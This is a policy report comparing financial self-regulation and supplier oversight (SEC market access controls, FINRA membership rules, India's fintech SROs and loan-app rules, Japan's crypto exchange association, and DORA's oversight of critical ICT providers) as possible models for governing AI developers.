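The rule requires two sets of controls. The financial controls must block orders that would take a client, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also catch likely errors, such as duplicates or orders with an implausible price or size. The regulatory controls must stop orders that would break a pre-trade rule and orders in securities the client may not trade. They must also keep unauthorised people out of the trading system and send reports of completed trades immediately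 to the broker's surveillance staff.

Suppose a fund has a $50 million credit limit with its broker and has already used $46 million. It sends an order for 100,000 shares at $30 each, worth $3 million, and the broker's system lets it through. A fault in the fund's software then sends the same order again. The broker's check for duplicates should stop it. If that fails, the credit limit should, because the second order would bring the total to $52 million. The broker, not the SEC, sets the limit, and it must be able to show that its controls are reasonably designed.

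The broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it cannot rely on a client's promise to install equivalent ones. A narrow exception applies to some regulatory controls when the client is also a registered broker and is better placed to apply them. Even then, the broker with market access keeps overall responsibility for the system, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

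### Knight Capital

The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, a large trading firm in New Jersey. The SEC (2013) traced the problem to 2005, when Knight moved code in its order router and left one function defective. Knight no longer meant to use the function but did not remove it. In late July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly while preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. When the market opened on 1 August, some of those orders triggered the old function. The router could no longer detect that it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

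In 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It traded more than 397 million shares and acquired unwanted positions worth several billion dollars. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

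Knight had no control that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it, a simple check that would have revealed the fault. It had limits on its financial exposure but had not connected them to the account in which the unwanted shares accumulated. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the router. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day.

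The rule requires a broker to review its controls regularly and its chief executive to certify them each year. In its review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and its 2012 certificate did not state that they complied with the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6 per cent of its loss, without admitting or denying the findings. It also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

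The fault was in the broker's own software, so the case offers little evidence of how well brokers restrain their clients. It shows that a firm can hold a licence, have a legal duty to maintain controls and still lack a basic one. It also shows how much a broker itself can stand to lose. If a client's program had failed in the same way, the broker would have been responsible for the trades, so it has a strong commercial reason to set sensible credit limits. It has less reason to catch a client who manipulates prices, because other investors bear most of the harm and the broker still earns its commission.

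### The firms that FINRA could watch but not question

A separate SEC rule allowed some dealers to stay outside FINRA. These firms were licensed, since they had registered with the SEC and belonged to at least one stock exchange, which acted as their self-regulator. But they also traded away from that exchange. FINRA has primary responsibility for such trading, and the law would normally have required the firms to join it.

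Rule 15b9-1 exempted them. The SEC created the exemption in 1965 for people who worked on the floor of an exchange and earned no more than $1,000 a year from trades elsewhere. In 1976 it stopped counting toward the $1,000 any income from trades that a dealer made for its own account through another registered broker. A firm with no customers could then trade as much as it liked outside its own exchange. This mattered little while most dealers worked on a single trading floor. By 2023 there were 24 exchanges and many private venues, and firms used computers to trade across all of them.

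The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023) measured how much the exempt firms traded in two sample months.

| | September 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered dealers on an exchange but outside FINRA | 73 | 64 |
| Of these, firms that placed orders in listed shares | 53 | 45 |
| Their off-exchange trading in listed shares | $440 billion | $405 billion |
| Share of all off-exchange trading in listed shares | 5.1% | 5.6% |
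| Their trading on exchanges they did not belong to | $311 billion | $262 billion |

In April 2023, 12 of the exempt firms accounted for 90 per cent of the group's off-exchange volume, and a single firm accounted for 55 per cent. The exempt firms also traded US government bonds, which do not trade on exchanges. In 2022, seven of the firms traded more than $6 trillion of these bonds on the larger electronic venues, about 3.7 per cent of the volume recorded in FINRA's reporting system.

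FINRA told the SEC that it already used the Consolidated Audit Trail to monitor orders and trades across the whole of the stock and options markets. Several exchanges also paid FINRA to supervise their members. Opponents of the change argued that these arrangements were enough. The exchange operator Cboe added that options traders usually bought and sold shares through a FINRA member, like any other customer, and that requiring them to join FINRA was no more useful than requiring every other customer to join.

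The SEC disagreed for several reasons. FINRA might see a suspicious pattern in the audit trail, but could not then demand documents from a non-member, interview its staff or bring a case against it. FINRA's contracts with exchanges could lapse, and they required FINRA to apply each exchange's rules instead of its own. None covered government bonds. Supervising the trader's broker allowed FINRA to act only against the broker. Another exchange would have to decide whether to pursue the trader, perhaps under different rules, so one party to a trade might be punished while the other escaped.

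Mark Uyeda, one of the SEC's five commissioners, voted against the change. Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on Final Rule Regarding Exemption for Certain Exchange Members*, pointed out that the firms already answered to an exchange and to the SEC, and that FINRA could report any suspicions to either. He saw little evidence that FINRA would supervise firms without customers better than the exchanges did, and the SEC conceded that the expected benefits were "largely qualitative". The SEC had also relied heavily on FINRA's submission, although FINRA would gain revenue from the new members. For government bonds, Uyeda thought the SEC could simply have made reporting a condition of the exemption.

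The figures in the SEC's release don't settle this dispute. FINRA identified exempt firms as potential respondents in 5 per cent of its market investigations in 2020 and 2021. That is close to their later share of off-exchange stock trading, so they don't obviously seem to have misbehaved more than other firms, although the two percentages cover different periods and kinds of trading. The release also doesn't count the investigations that failed because FINRA lacked jurisdiction, which would be the most direct measure of what indirect supervision had missed. The SEC's case is strongest on government bonds, where no exchange could supervise the trading in FINRA's place.

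The amended rule took effect in November 2023, and firms had until 6 September 2024 to comply. It kept two narrow exemptions, for orders that an exchange passes to another venue to get a better price and for share trades that form part of a combined stock and option order. Other firms had to join FINRA or trade only on exchanges they belonged to. FINRA planned to process their applications within 60 days, according to Sidley's *US SEC Adopts Amendments to Expand FINRA Oversight of Proprietary Trading Firms* (2023).

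### The failed attempt to license more traders

Narrowing the exemption affected only firms that had already registered as dealers. Many hedge funds and other large traders had never registered. They relied on an exclusion in the 1934 Act, which defines a dealer as someone in the business of buying and selling securities for their own account, but excludes people who do so "not as a part of a regular business".

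In February 2024, the SEC voted 3–2 to broaden its definition of a "regular business". The new rule applied to anyone with at least $50 million in assets who met either of two tests (Wink, Culhaci and Behar, 2025, *SEC Withdraws Appeal of Court Decision to Vacate Its Dealer Rules*). The first covered traders who regularly offered both to buy and to sell the same security at or near the best available prices. The second covered those who earned most of their revenue from the gap between buying and selling prices, or from payments that trading venues make to attract such offers. These traders would have had to register by 29 April 2025 and join a self-regulator such as FINRA.

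The SEC argued that algorithmic traders now did the work of traditional dealers without a dealer's obligations. Associations of fund managers and cryptocurrency firms sued the SEC in separate cases. On 21 November 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for the fund managers in its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2024). It ruled for the cryptocurrency associations the same day.

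The court reasoned mainly that a dealer must have customers. It cited financial and legal books from the 1930s that described a dealer as someone who buys from and sells to clients, and concluded that Congress had used the word in this sense. The SEC argued that trading "for one's own account" meant only that a dealer traded at its own risk. The court thought this reading left no workable distinction between a dealer and a trader. It also noted that the SEC had needed to exempt the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which might otherwise have counted as an unregistered dealer.

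The court struck down the whole rule. The SEC appealed on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. A month later it asked to withdraw the appeal. By then its acting chairman was Uyeda, who had also voted against this rule. The SEC's *Unopposed Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal* (2025), filed in the cryptocurrency case, gives no reason. The appeals court granted the request in both cases, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Grants SEC’s Voluntary Dismissal Of Appeals In ‘Dealer Rule’ Cases* (2025).

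The SEC can still bring cases under the statute itself. It has won several against companies that trade convertible debt (loans the lender can exchange for shares), even though these companies had no obvious customers, as Mondaq's *SEC's Dealer Rule Vacated* notes. But it cannot require a whole class of traders to register by changing a definition. When it narrowed Rule 15b9-1, it withdrew an exemption from a duty Congress had already imposed. The dealer rule would have imposed that duty on new firms, and the court held that this exceeded the SEC's authority.

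The defeat did not affect the Market Access Rule. A hedge fund that escaped registration must still send its orders through a broker's controls if it uses that broker's access to an exchange.

### What a broker can see and stop

A broker sees a client's order before it reaches the market and can block it in a fraction of a second, much faster than any regulator could. But the broker sees only the orders that pass through its own systems. If the fund in the earlier example had accounts with three brokers and a $50 million limit at each, it could commit $150 million without breaching any limit. A manipulator can also sell through one broker to push a price down and buy through another. Each broker then sees only half of the scheme, which may look like ordinary trading.

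Even a broker that handled all of a client's trades would miss some misconduct. An order based on stolen inside information can have a normal price and size. Finding out why the client placed it requires reading the client's emails and questioning its staff, which a broker can request but cannot compel. The audit trail lets regulators combine orders from different brokers, but only after the client has placed them, and it does not record the client's reasons.

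A broker can refuse a client it distrusts, but the client may find another broker that is less suspicious or more eager for the commission. Bylaw 1101 largely avoids this problem because every NFA member has to refuse the same firms and can easily check whether a firm is registered. It is much harder to tell whether a client trades honestly, and two careful brokers could reach different conclusions about the same client.

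## Fintech in India and crypto exchanges in Japan: associations with mixed membership

FINRA and the NFA govern firms that mostly hold a public registration. An association that mixes licensed and unlicensed firms is a closer comparison for an AI industry body. India has such associations for fintech (the use of software to deliver financial services), and Japan has one for cryptocurrency exchanges.

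### An SRO for firms the central bank does not regulate

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, supervises banks and other licensed lenders. It does not directly regulate many of the technology companies that work with them, such as those whose apps find borrowers for a bank. The RBI's *Framework for Self-Regulatory Organisation(s) in the FinTech Sector*, issued on 30 May 2024, explains how an industry association can become a recognised SRO for these companies.

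The framework defines fintechs broadly, as firms that provide technology for delivering financial products or complying with financial regulation. Members should mainly be firms that no financial regulator currently supervises. Some licensed firms may also join, including platforms that match individual lenders with borrowers, but banks may not. The SRO must be an Indian company, though it can admit foreign fintechs.

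Membership is voluntary, and the RBI promises only to encourage it. The SRO gets its authority from the agreement that each member signs, so it binds unlicensed firms that join by contract, with the RBI's endorsement.

To get that endorsement, an association must be a not-for-profit company with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees (roughly $240,000 at the time), and no shareholder may hold 10 per cent or more. It must also show that its members represent firms of all sizes and activities, or present a plan to achieve this. The RBI can refuse or revoke recognition if the membership remains too narrow.

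This last condition stops a few large companies from presenting themselves as the whole sector. But it also gives the SRO a reason to be lenient, because members that dislike its discipline can leave, and the SRO could lose its recognition if too many do.

At least a third of the SRO's directors, including the chair, must be independent of the industry. Most of the remaining directors must represent firms that are not directly regulated. The RBI can place observers on the board and, after a hearing, remove directors or managers.

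### What the SRO must do

The SRO must write a code of conduct suited to its members' different activities and set baseline standards for technology, disclosure, data privacy and advertising. It also drafts model contracts, such as one between a lender and an app that finds borrowers for it. Members can depart from a model contract but should record how and why.

The RBI must approve any accreditation scheme in advance, but the framework does not require it to approve the code itself. This is lighter supervision than FINRA receives, since FINRA submits all its rules to the SEC. The RBI chooses the body, inspects it and can withdraw its recognition, but leaves the industry to draft most of the code. The code cannot replace or override any law that already applies to a member.

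The SRO must also monitor the sector for misconduct. The framework calls for "adequate powers to investigate" members, but says only that fintechs "should be encouraged" to report their activities. Any power to demand documents would have to come from the membership agreement. A fintech that ignored such a demand could lose its membership but would still have the right to do business.

The SRO also needs a system for handling customers' complaints and cases of fraud, mis-selling, unauthorised transactions and other harm to users, whether it discovers the problem itself or the RBI refers it. It settles disputes between members as well.

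The SRO can counsel, caution, reprimand or expel a member, and expulsion can be permanent. It may also impose fines, but they must be "reasonable and not prohibitive". An expelled firm can stay in business, and the framework, unlike the membership boycott in US futures markets, does not forbid members to deal with it.

The SRO's reports to the RBI may therefore matter more than its penalties. The SRO must notify the RBI of any member's major violation of the law or regulatory requirements. It also sends regular returns, an annual report, and data on fintechs' products and scale of operation. The RBI can inspect the SRO's books at the SRO's expense. A warning about an unlicensed firm could lead the RBI to question the licensed companies that work with it, or to regulate the firm's activity directly. The framework asks the SRO to advise on how far such regulation should go.

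The SRO must also act as its members' collective voice in dealings with the RBI, so it has to report a member's serious violation to an authority that it lobbies on that member's behalf. The framework tells the SRO to look beyond the self-interest of particular members, but this does little to protect it from pressure by the sector as a whole.

### The Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment

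The Reserve Bank of India recognised the first fintech SRO, the Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment (FACE), on 28 August 2024. It had received three applications. It returned one, with permission to resubmit after meeting certain requirements, and was still examining the third.

FACE began as an association of fintech lenders. FACE said its members accounted for about 80 per cent of India's digital lending by volume, according to Republic World's *Reserve Bank of India grants self-regulatory status to fintech association FACE* (2024). Membership grew from 60 firms to about 275 in the following year, according to Kawale's *FACE membership grows fourfold to 275 a year after SRO recognition* (2025). The new members included payment companies and suppliers of compliance software, and FACE offered free membership to smaller firms.

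FACE's 275 members would be 18 to 28 per cent of the 1,000 to 1,500 relevant companies it has identified. It hopes to enrol about three-quarters of those companies within three years. But Business Standard cites a Ministry of Finance figure of 10,244 fintech entities, which would put FACE's share below 3 per cent.

Share of lending volume is a poor measure of how many abusive apps FACE can reach, although FACE's coverage looks better by that measure. A small app that harasses its borrowers adds little to total volume and has little reason to join a body that might investigate it.

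FACE's *Code of Conduct*, which the lending app Kissht has posted on its website, covers members' dealings with anyone to whom they offer a financial product online. It adds to legal requirements, and the law prevails where the two conflict. Members that break the code may face sanctions.

FACE has published little about how it uses them. Its chief executive, Sugandh Saxena, told Kawale that it monitors the press, social media, market intelligence and complaints. In a few cases it found companies not meeting the regulator's requirements or expectations. FACE contacted them, and they agreed to change and sent evidence that they had. Saxena did not disclose the number of non-compliance cases.

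A private conversation may be the quickest way to help customers when a firm has misunderstood a rule. But other firms can't learn from a correction they don't hear about, and outsiders can't judge whether FACE treats its large members as strictly as its small ones. FINRA publishes a monthly list of disciplinary actions, so its critics can at least debate the figures.

On 10 September 2026 the RBI recognised another fintech SRO, the Unified Fintech Forum (Reserve Bank of India, *Recognition of Self-Regulatory Organisation in the FinTech Sector (SRO-FT)*, 2026). Firms can belong to both the Forum and FACE. Competition might improve their training and advice, but it also lets a firm that finds FACE too strict join the Forum instead. The framework does not require one SRO to refuse a firm that the other has expelled.

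The RBI recognises SROs for its licensed firms under separate frameworks. It issued one for payment system operators in 2020 and a general one for regulated entities in March 2024, according to FinTech BizNews' *SRPA Recognised As An SRO For PSOs* (2025). It chose to build the fintech body around firms that had no licence instead of extending these schemes.

### How a lender answers for an app

The RBI has more influence over loan apps through the companies that fund their loans. Many apps find the borrower, collect the paperwork and chase repayments, while a bank or a licensed finance company makes the loan. The RBI's rules define the company behind such an app as a lending service provider and treat it as the lender's agent.

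The RBI issued guidelines on these arrangements in September 2022 and replaced them with fuller directions on 8 May 2025 (Mondaq, *Rewriting the Rules of Digital Lending*). The RBI's copy of the May directions is now marked "Withdrawn". For non-bank finance companies, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) included a chapter on digital lending in new directions issued on 28 November 2025 and updated in July 2026. The chapter opens with the same subjects as the May directions, starting with arrangements between lenders and service providers.

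In the May directions, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) cited mis-selling, breaches of privacy, exorbitant interest rates and unethical debt collection among its reasons for acting. The directions required the lender to examine a provider's technical ability, privacy policies and past conduct before signing a contract, and to review its behaviour regularly afterwards. They did not require an app to obtain a licence, but the lender remained "fully responsible and liable for all acts and omissions" of the provider.

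Several of the rules limited what an app could do even if its lender was inattentive. With narrow exceptions, the loan had to go straight from the lender's bank account to the borrower's, and repayments had to go straight back. The lender had to pay the provider's fees itself, so the app could not deduct them from the loan. Lenders also had to ensure that apps did not read a borrower's files, call logs or contacts, which a debt collector could use to shame her in front of her family and colleagues.

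A borrower could cancel a loan within a cooling-off period of at least one day by repaying it along with a proportionate share of its annual cost. The lender could keep a reasonable processing fee if it had disclosed the fee in advance. From November 2025, an app that worked with several lenders had to show borrowers every matching offer in a comparable form, without designs intended to steer them toward a particular one.

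Some providers promise to cover part of a lender's losses if borrowers default. This gives the provider a reason to choose borrowers carefully, but the lender has less reason to check them. The directions therefore required lenders to assess borrowers' credit properly even with a guarantee, and to obtain evidence that the provider could pay.

Lenders also had to report to the RBI every app they used, and the RBI publishes the list. A senior official at each lender, normally the chief compliance officer, had to certify that the entries were correct and the apps compliant. The RBI does not verify the entries, and under the directions a listing was not an endorsement. Borrowers can use the list to see which licensed lender claims responsibility for an app, but a false entry could stay there until someone noticed it.

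### One abusive loan app

A hypothetical app finds borrowers for a licensed finance company. The company sends a customer's 10,000-rupee loan to the app's own bank account. The app keeps 1,500 as a fee and passes on 8,500, but the customer must repay the full 10,000 after a month. The fee is about 18 per cent of what she receives, before any interest. The app also copies her contact list and messages her relatives about the debt when she pays late.

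If the app belongs to FACE, the customer can complain to FACE, which can ask the app for an explanation, reprimand it or expel it. FACE must tell the RBI if it finds a major violation of the lending rules. If the app never joined, FACE cannot punish it but can still tell the RBI what it has learned, since the framework asks an SRO to collect market intelligence for the RBI. In either case, the app can keep operating as long as the finance company keeps funding it.

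Under the lending rules, the customer can complain to the app or to the finance company, but the finance company is responsible for resolving the complaint. If it rejects the complaint or does not reply within 30 days, she can go to the RBI's ombudsman scheme. The payment to the app's account, the deducted fee and the copied contacts all breach the May 2025 rules, and the company is liable for each even if it did not know about it. The RBI can then act against the company's licence. The company can end its contract with the app, which leaves the app without money to lend.

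The RBI used this power in May 2022, before it issued the first set of guidelines. It cancelled the registrations of five finance companies over loans made through third-party apps, citing excessive interest and harassment of borrowers. The apps' owners kept their companies but could no longer lend through those five licences.

If a lender drops an app, the app's operator can look for another lender. The new lender must check the operator's past conduct, but a less careful one may accept the operator's account of what went wrong. A permanent public record of apps that lenders had dropped for misconduct would help with this check, and an SRO would be well placed to keep one.

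Neither route works if an app has no licensed lender behind it and has not joined an SRO. MicroSave Consulting's *FACE Customer Survey Report on Unauthorised Loan Apps* (2024) describes how growth in digital lending attracted scammers who push illegal apps. If such an app lends its operators' own money, or steals fees and personal data, it has no regulated partner for the RBI to punish. The police and the app stores must deal with it, though a cautious borrower might notice that no lender has listed it. India's arrangements work best against apps that misbehave but depend on licensed lenders.

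### The central bank's committee on AI

Kawale reports that FACE is considering how to include AI companies that serve the financial sector. Many of these would be suppliers to banks and lenders and would hold no financial licence.

In August 2025, a committee appointed by the RBI published its report on a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (FREE-AI). One of its 26 recommendations was that a recognised SRO or industry body develop and maintain a toolkit for testing AI systems. Banks and other regulated firms could use it to check their systems for qualities such as fairness, transparency and robustness, and to demonstrate the results.

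Under this proposal the industry would supply the tests, and the regulated firm would remain responsible for passing them. The recommendation created no duty by itself and gave the SRO no power over the company that built the model. But a bank that had to show good results on the toolkit would probably ask its AI supplier for the necessary information, and might buy from someone else if the supplier refused. The toolkit could therefore affect an unlicensed developer outside the SRO.

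### Japan's association of crypto exchanges

In April 2017, Japan began requiring cryptocurrency exchanges to register with its Financial Services Agency (FSA) under an amended Payment Services Act. Exchanges already in business could continue while the FSA considered their applications. One of them, Coincheck, lost cryptocurrency worth about 58 billion yen to hackers in January 2018.

That spring, the 16 exchanges that had completed registration founded what is now the Japan Virtual and Crypto Assets Exchange Association. In October the FSA certified it as a self-regulator under the Act. The association writes rules, checks that members follow them and handles customers' complaints. The FSA supervises it and can withdraw the certification.

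Registered exchanges join as Class 1 members, and companies that have applied for registration or plan to do so join as Class 2 members. The association can therefore set expectations for a firm before it has a licence, and the firm has a good reason to cooperate because it wants one. In India, by contrast, an unlicensed member may never need the regulator's permission.

### Equivalent rules or no registration

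Membership of the Japanese association is formally voluntary. But under an amendment to the Payment Services Act that took effect in May 2020, the FSA must refuse to register an exchange outside the association unless the exchange has internal rules equivalent to the association's and a system for complying with them.

For example, if the association limited the share of customers' coins that members could keep on computers connected to the internet, an exchange outside the association would have to write a comparable limit itself, persuade the FSA that it was equivalent, and show that it had the staff and systems to apply it. An exchange that stays outside therefore avoids the membership fees, but it must still follow similar rules and has no vote on the association's rules.

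The requirement continues after registration, because the FSA can revoke the registration of an exchange that later meets one of the grounds for refusal. An exchange that left the association to escape a new rule could therefore lose its business if it failed to adopt an equivalent one. This removes much of the advantage of resigning, though membership remains voluntary.

The association cannot refuse a registration, and the public regulator, the FSA, makes the final decision on whether a non-member's rules are good enough. Even so, the association is a private body whose rule changes can affect what a non-member must do to keep a public licence. In the United States, such an arrangement could face a challenge under the private nondelegation doctrine.

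This requirement may move to a different statute. In December 2025, a working group advising the FSA recommended moving the regulation of crypto-assets to the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, which governs securities firms. That Act has a similar test for firms that do not belong to their self-regulatory body, so the move would not necessarily weaken the requirement.

### When the association was slow

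A requirement that non-members have rules equivalent to the association's is only as strict as the association's own rules. If the association delays a difficult rule, neither members nor non-members have to follow it.

The FSA faced this problem with money laundering. In 2022 the *Financial Times* reported, citing minutes of the association's board meetings, that the agency had sharply criticised the association for delays in writing its rules. The FSA also complained that it could not tell how the board deliberated or reached its decisions.

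One of the rules at issue in this period was the "travel rule", an international standard that requires an exchange sending cryptocurrency to pass on information about the sender and the recipient. The FSA asked the association in March 2021 to prepare for it. Despite the delay, the association's version took effect in April 2022, about 14 months before the statutory version followed in June 2023.

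Exchanges also complained about slow coin reviews. The association reviewed each new coin before a member could offer it, and applications accumulated. In March 2022 it introduced a "green list" of coins that members could add without the full review. A coin qualified if at least three member exchanges offered it and the first of them had begun doing so at least six months earlier. The list reduced repeated work on familiar coins but did not speed up reviews of coins that no member had yet offered.

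The association had been slow both to restrict its members and to let them sell new products. A shortage of staff or expertise explains both delays better than capture by the industry does. Capture could explain the delay in writing the money-laundering rules, but not the queue for new coins, which made the exchanges lose business. AI developers would risk similar delays if they had a small secretariat evaluate every new model.

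### Which firms each arrangement reaches

| | India's fintech SROs | India's lending rules | Japan's association and the equivalent-rules requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed firms it reaches | Fintechs that choose to join | Apps that work for a licensed lender | Exchanges that want to register |
| Who imposes the penalty | The SRO | The RBI punishes the lender, which can drop the app | The FSA, while the association disciplines its members |
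| Heaviest consequence for the firm | Expulsion, after which it can keep operating | Loss of its source of loans | Refusal or loss of registration |
| Firms that escape | Non-members | Apps with no licensed lender | Exchanges that serve Japanese customers without registering |

Foreign exchanges that ignore the registration requirement are Japan's counterpart to India's illegal loan apps. The FSA can publish warnings about them but has no registration to revoke. *Nikkei* reported that in February 2025 the FSA asked Apple and Google to stop offering the apps of five unregistered exchanges. The request put pressure on companies the exchanges needed to reach customers, although neither Apple nor Google belonged to the crypto association.

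AI developers could set up a body like FACE without any new licensing law. It could write a code, collect information and warn a regulator about its members, but it could do little to a developer that preferred to leave. Japan's requirement would give such a body much more influence over outsiders if developers needed a registration that the government could refuse. New York's registration duty for large developers would not be enough unless the state could also refuse applicants.

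## Bank supervisors and the technology companies that supply banks

An Indian lender answers to the central bank for the apps that find its borrowers. Bank supervisors elsewhere also hold banks responsible for their suppliers, some of which are much larger. Many banks keep their records and run their software, including AI models, on computers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which do not need a financial licence to provide this service. American examiners can inspect the work a technology company does for a bank. The European Union and the United Kingdom also supervise a few of the most important suppliers directly, but only for the services they sell to financial firms.

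### Examining a supplier's work in the United States

The Bank Service Company Act stops banks from avoiding examination of work such as bookkeeping by hiring another company to do it. When a bank that a federal agency regularly examines pays another company for a service the Act covers, the agency may regulate and examine that work, wherever it is done. It may do so "to the same extent as if" the bank did the work on its own premises, according to the text on GovInfo, the US government's online archive of laws.

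The supplier does not have to agree to let the agency examine its work. Under an older version of the law, reproduced in Justia's *Services to nonstockholders or nonmembers*, a bank could not hire a supplier until both had given the agency satisfactory assurances that it could examine the work. Congress replaced this condition in 1978 with a duty to notify the agency, according to the amendment history on GovInfo. The bank must report the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or of the start of the work, whichever comes first. The agency may therefore learn of a supplier only after it has been handling the bank's data for weeks.

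If a bank hires an AI company to run a model that reads loan applications, examiners could ask the company how it protects the applicants' data, how it checks the model's output and how quickly it could restore the service after a failure. They could not use the same power to ask about a model the company runs for a hospital, because the Act covers only the company's service to the bank.

The power also depends on what the bank buys. The Act covers only services "authorized under this chapter", a list that began with clerical work such as sorting cheques and posting interest. Reading loan applications resembles that work. But if the bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer performs no service for the bank, so examiners can look only at how the bank uses the model.

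The Act is less clear about what an agency can do to a supplier that performs badly. It lets an agency treat a bank service company, a firm in which banks themselves invest, as if it were an insured bank, and so use its full enforcement powers, which include fines and orders to stop a practice. In the US Code (GPO, 2010), the rule on other suppliers is in a separate subsection that mentions regulation and examination but does not repeat this provision. Another subsection lets the agencies issue orders needed to carry out the Act, so a supplier could not safely assume that it was immune. The agency clearly has power over the bank, however, and the bank can end the contract.

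### The contracts European banks must obtain

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. It sets rules for how they manage the risk that their information and communication technology (ICT) fails or comes under attack. Much of this technology comes from outside companies, so DORA also specifies what firms must include in their contracts with these suppliers.

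Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists the main requirements for a bank's contract with a technology supplier. The supplier must tell the bank about incidents, help it deal with them, and have plans to continue or recover the service after a disaster. The bank must be able to get its data in a usable form and have it returned or deleted when the contract ends. The contract must also set conditions for subcontracting, require the supplier to cooperate with the bank's regulators, and give the bank the right to audit the supplier and to terminate the contract.

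Stricter terms apply when the service supports a "critical or important function", such as making payments. The supplier must take part in threat-led penetration testing, in which hired testers attack the bank's live systems using real attackers' methods. It has further obligations concerning its subcontractors.

A small bank would normally be unlikely to get such terms from a large cloud company. DORA strengthens the bank's position by requiring every financial firm in the EU to obtain much the same terms. A supplier that refuses therefore risks losing the whole European financial sector, just as a futures firm outside the National Futures Association loses every member's business. However, DORA leaves the bank to enforce the contract, and a bank that depends heavily on its supplier may hesitate to use its right to leave.

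The rules apply to AI suppliers as they do to other suppliers. On 31 July 2026, the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate the supervision of banking, insurance and securities markets, issued a joint statement on frontier models. *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) sets out actions financial firms could take to reduce the ICT risks these models create. It emphasises preventing, detecting and managing cyberattacks, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

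Mondaq notes that the statement places no new legal duties on AI developers, but expects developers that supply financial firms to face questions from their customers about the points in the statement. A developer could decline to answer a supervisor's letter that was not addressed to it, but would find it harder to ignore the same questions from several hundred banks.

Some of the risk described in the statement comes from models that a bank never bought. A criminal could use a publicly available model to find weaknesses in a bank's software, whether or not the bank has a contract with the developer. The supervisors' remedy is for the bank to strengthen its defences. The supervisors have no contract through which to ask the developer to withhold the model or limit what it can do.

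### The nineteen critical suppliers

DORA also allows the ESAs to supervise some suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the ESAs chose these suppliers. Financial firms must keep registers of their ICT contracts, and the ESAs used these to see which suppliers the sector relied on. They then assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its part in critical functions and how easily its customers could replace it. A supplier that the ESAs consider critical has six weeks to object before the final decision, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. Some companies are exempt, including those that serve only their own corporate group or operate only within one country.

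The ESAs published the first list on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 companies, which fall roughly into five lines of business.

| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing and business software | Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, IBM, Microsoft Ireland Operations, Oracle Nederland, SAP |
| Consulting and IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
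| Telecommunications | Colt Technology Services, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix (EMEA), InterXion HeadQuarters |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, LSEG Data and Risk |

The ESAs did not designate any company on the list for developing AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral are absent. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM develop AI models, but they are on the list as suppliers of ICT services to finance. Google's designated company is the Irish subsidiary that sells cloud services, not Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the Gemini models.

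The ESAs could designate a specialist AI developer later if enough banks came to depend on it. The criteria measure that dependence, not the danger a model poses to the public. If banks could switch to a rival's model within a week, the developer would be a weak candidate for designation, however capable its models were. If a developer sells to banks through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, the cloud company holds the contract with the bank and is the more obvious company to supervise.

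### What the overseer can do to a supplier

One of the three ESAs acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. It can request information, open investigations and inspect premises, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*. After reviewing how the supplier manages risk, it can recommend changes. Under Article 35 of DORA, these may cover security measures such as software updates and encryption, the terms on which the supplier serves financial firms, and its use of subcontractors.

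The overseer's recommendations could affect an AI developer that has not itself been designated. If a critical supplier plans to subcontract part of an important service to a company outside the EU, the overseer can recommend against it when it sees a clear and serious risk to the EU's financial stability. A cloud company might receive such a recommendation about a model from an American or Chinese developer. Having to show a risk to financial stability is a high standard for one component of a service.

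A supplier can reject the overseer's recommendations, but it must say within 60 days whether it will follow them or explain why it won't. The overseer can tell the public if the supplier does not reply or gives an inadequate explanation. DORA allows financial penalties only for obstructing the overseer, for example by withholding information, refusing an inspection or failing to report on what the supplier has done about a recommendation, and not for rejecting the recommendation itself.

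The penalty for obstruction is a daily payment of up to 1 per cent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over the whole period. That is roughly 0.5 per cent of its annual turnover, which is enough to make a large company answer a supervisor's questions but hardly enough to make it change its business.

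DORA's strongest measure works through the banks. Even if the supplier refuses to act, the bank's own supervisor tells the bank about the risks the overseer has found, and the bank must take them into account. If the bank fails to deal with them adequately, the supervisor can warn it that a formal decision may follow. As a last resort, under Article 42, the supervisor can order the bank to suspend some or all of its use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risks or, where necessary, to end the contract.

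This power is hardest to use against the suppliers that banks depend on most. If a bank's payments run on a single cloud, an order to stop using it could cause the interruption that DORA is meant to prevent. An AI assistant that drafts emails for staff would be much easier to suspend. The threat against a large supplier is more credible if banks have a working alternative. Libnanews' *Banks* reports that the European Central Bank's supervisory priorities for 2027 to 2029 include a review of banks' dependence on cloud companies and of their ability to keep critical functions going if a supplier can't provide them.

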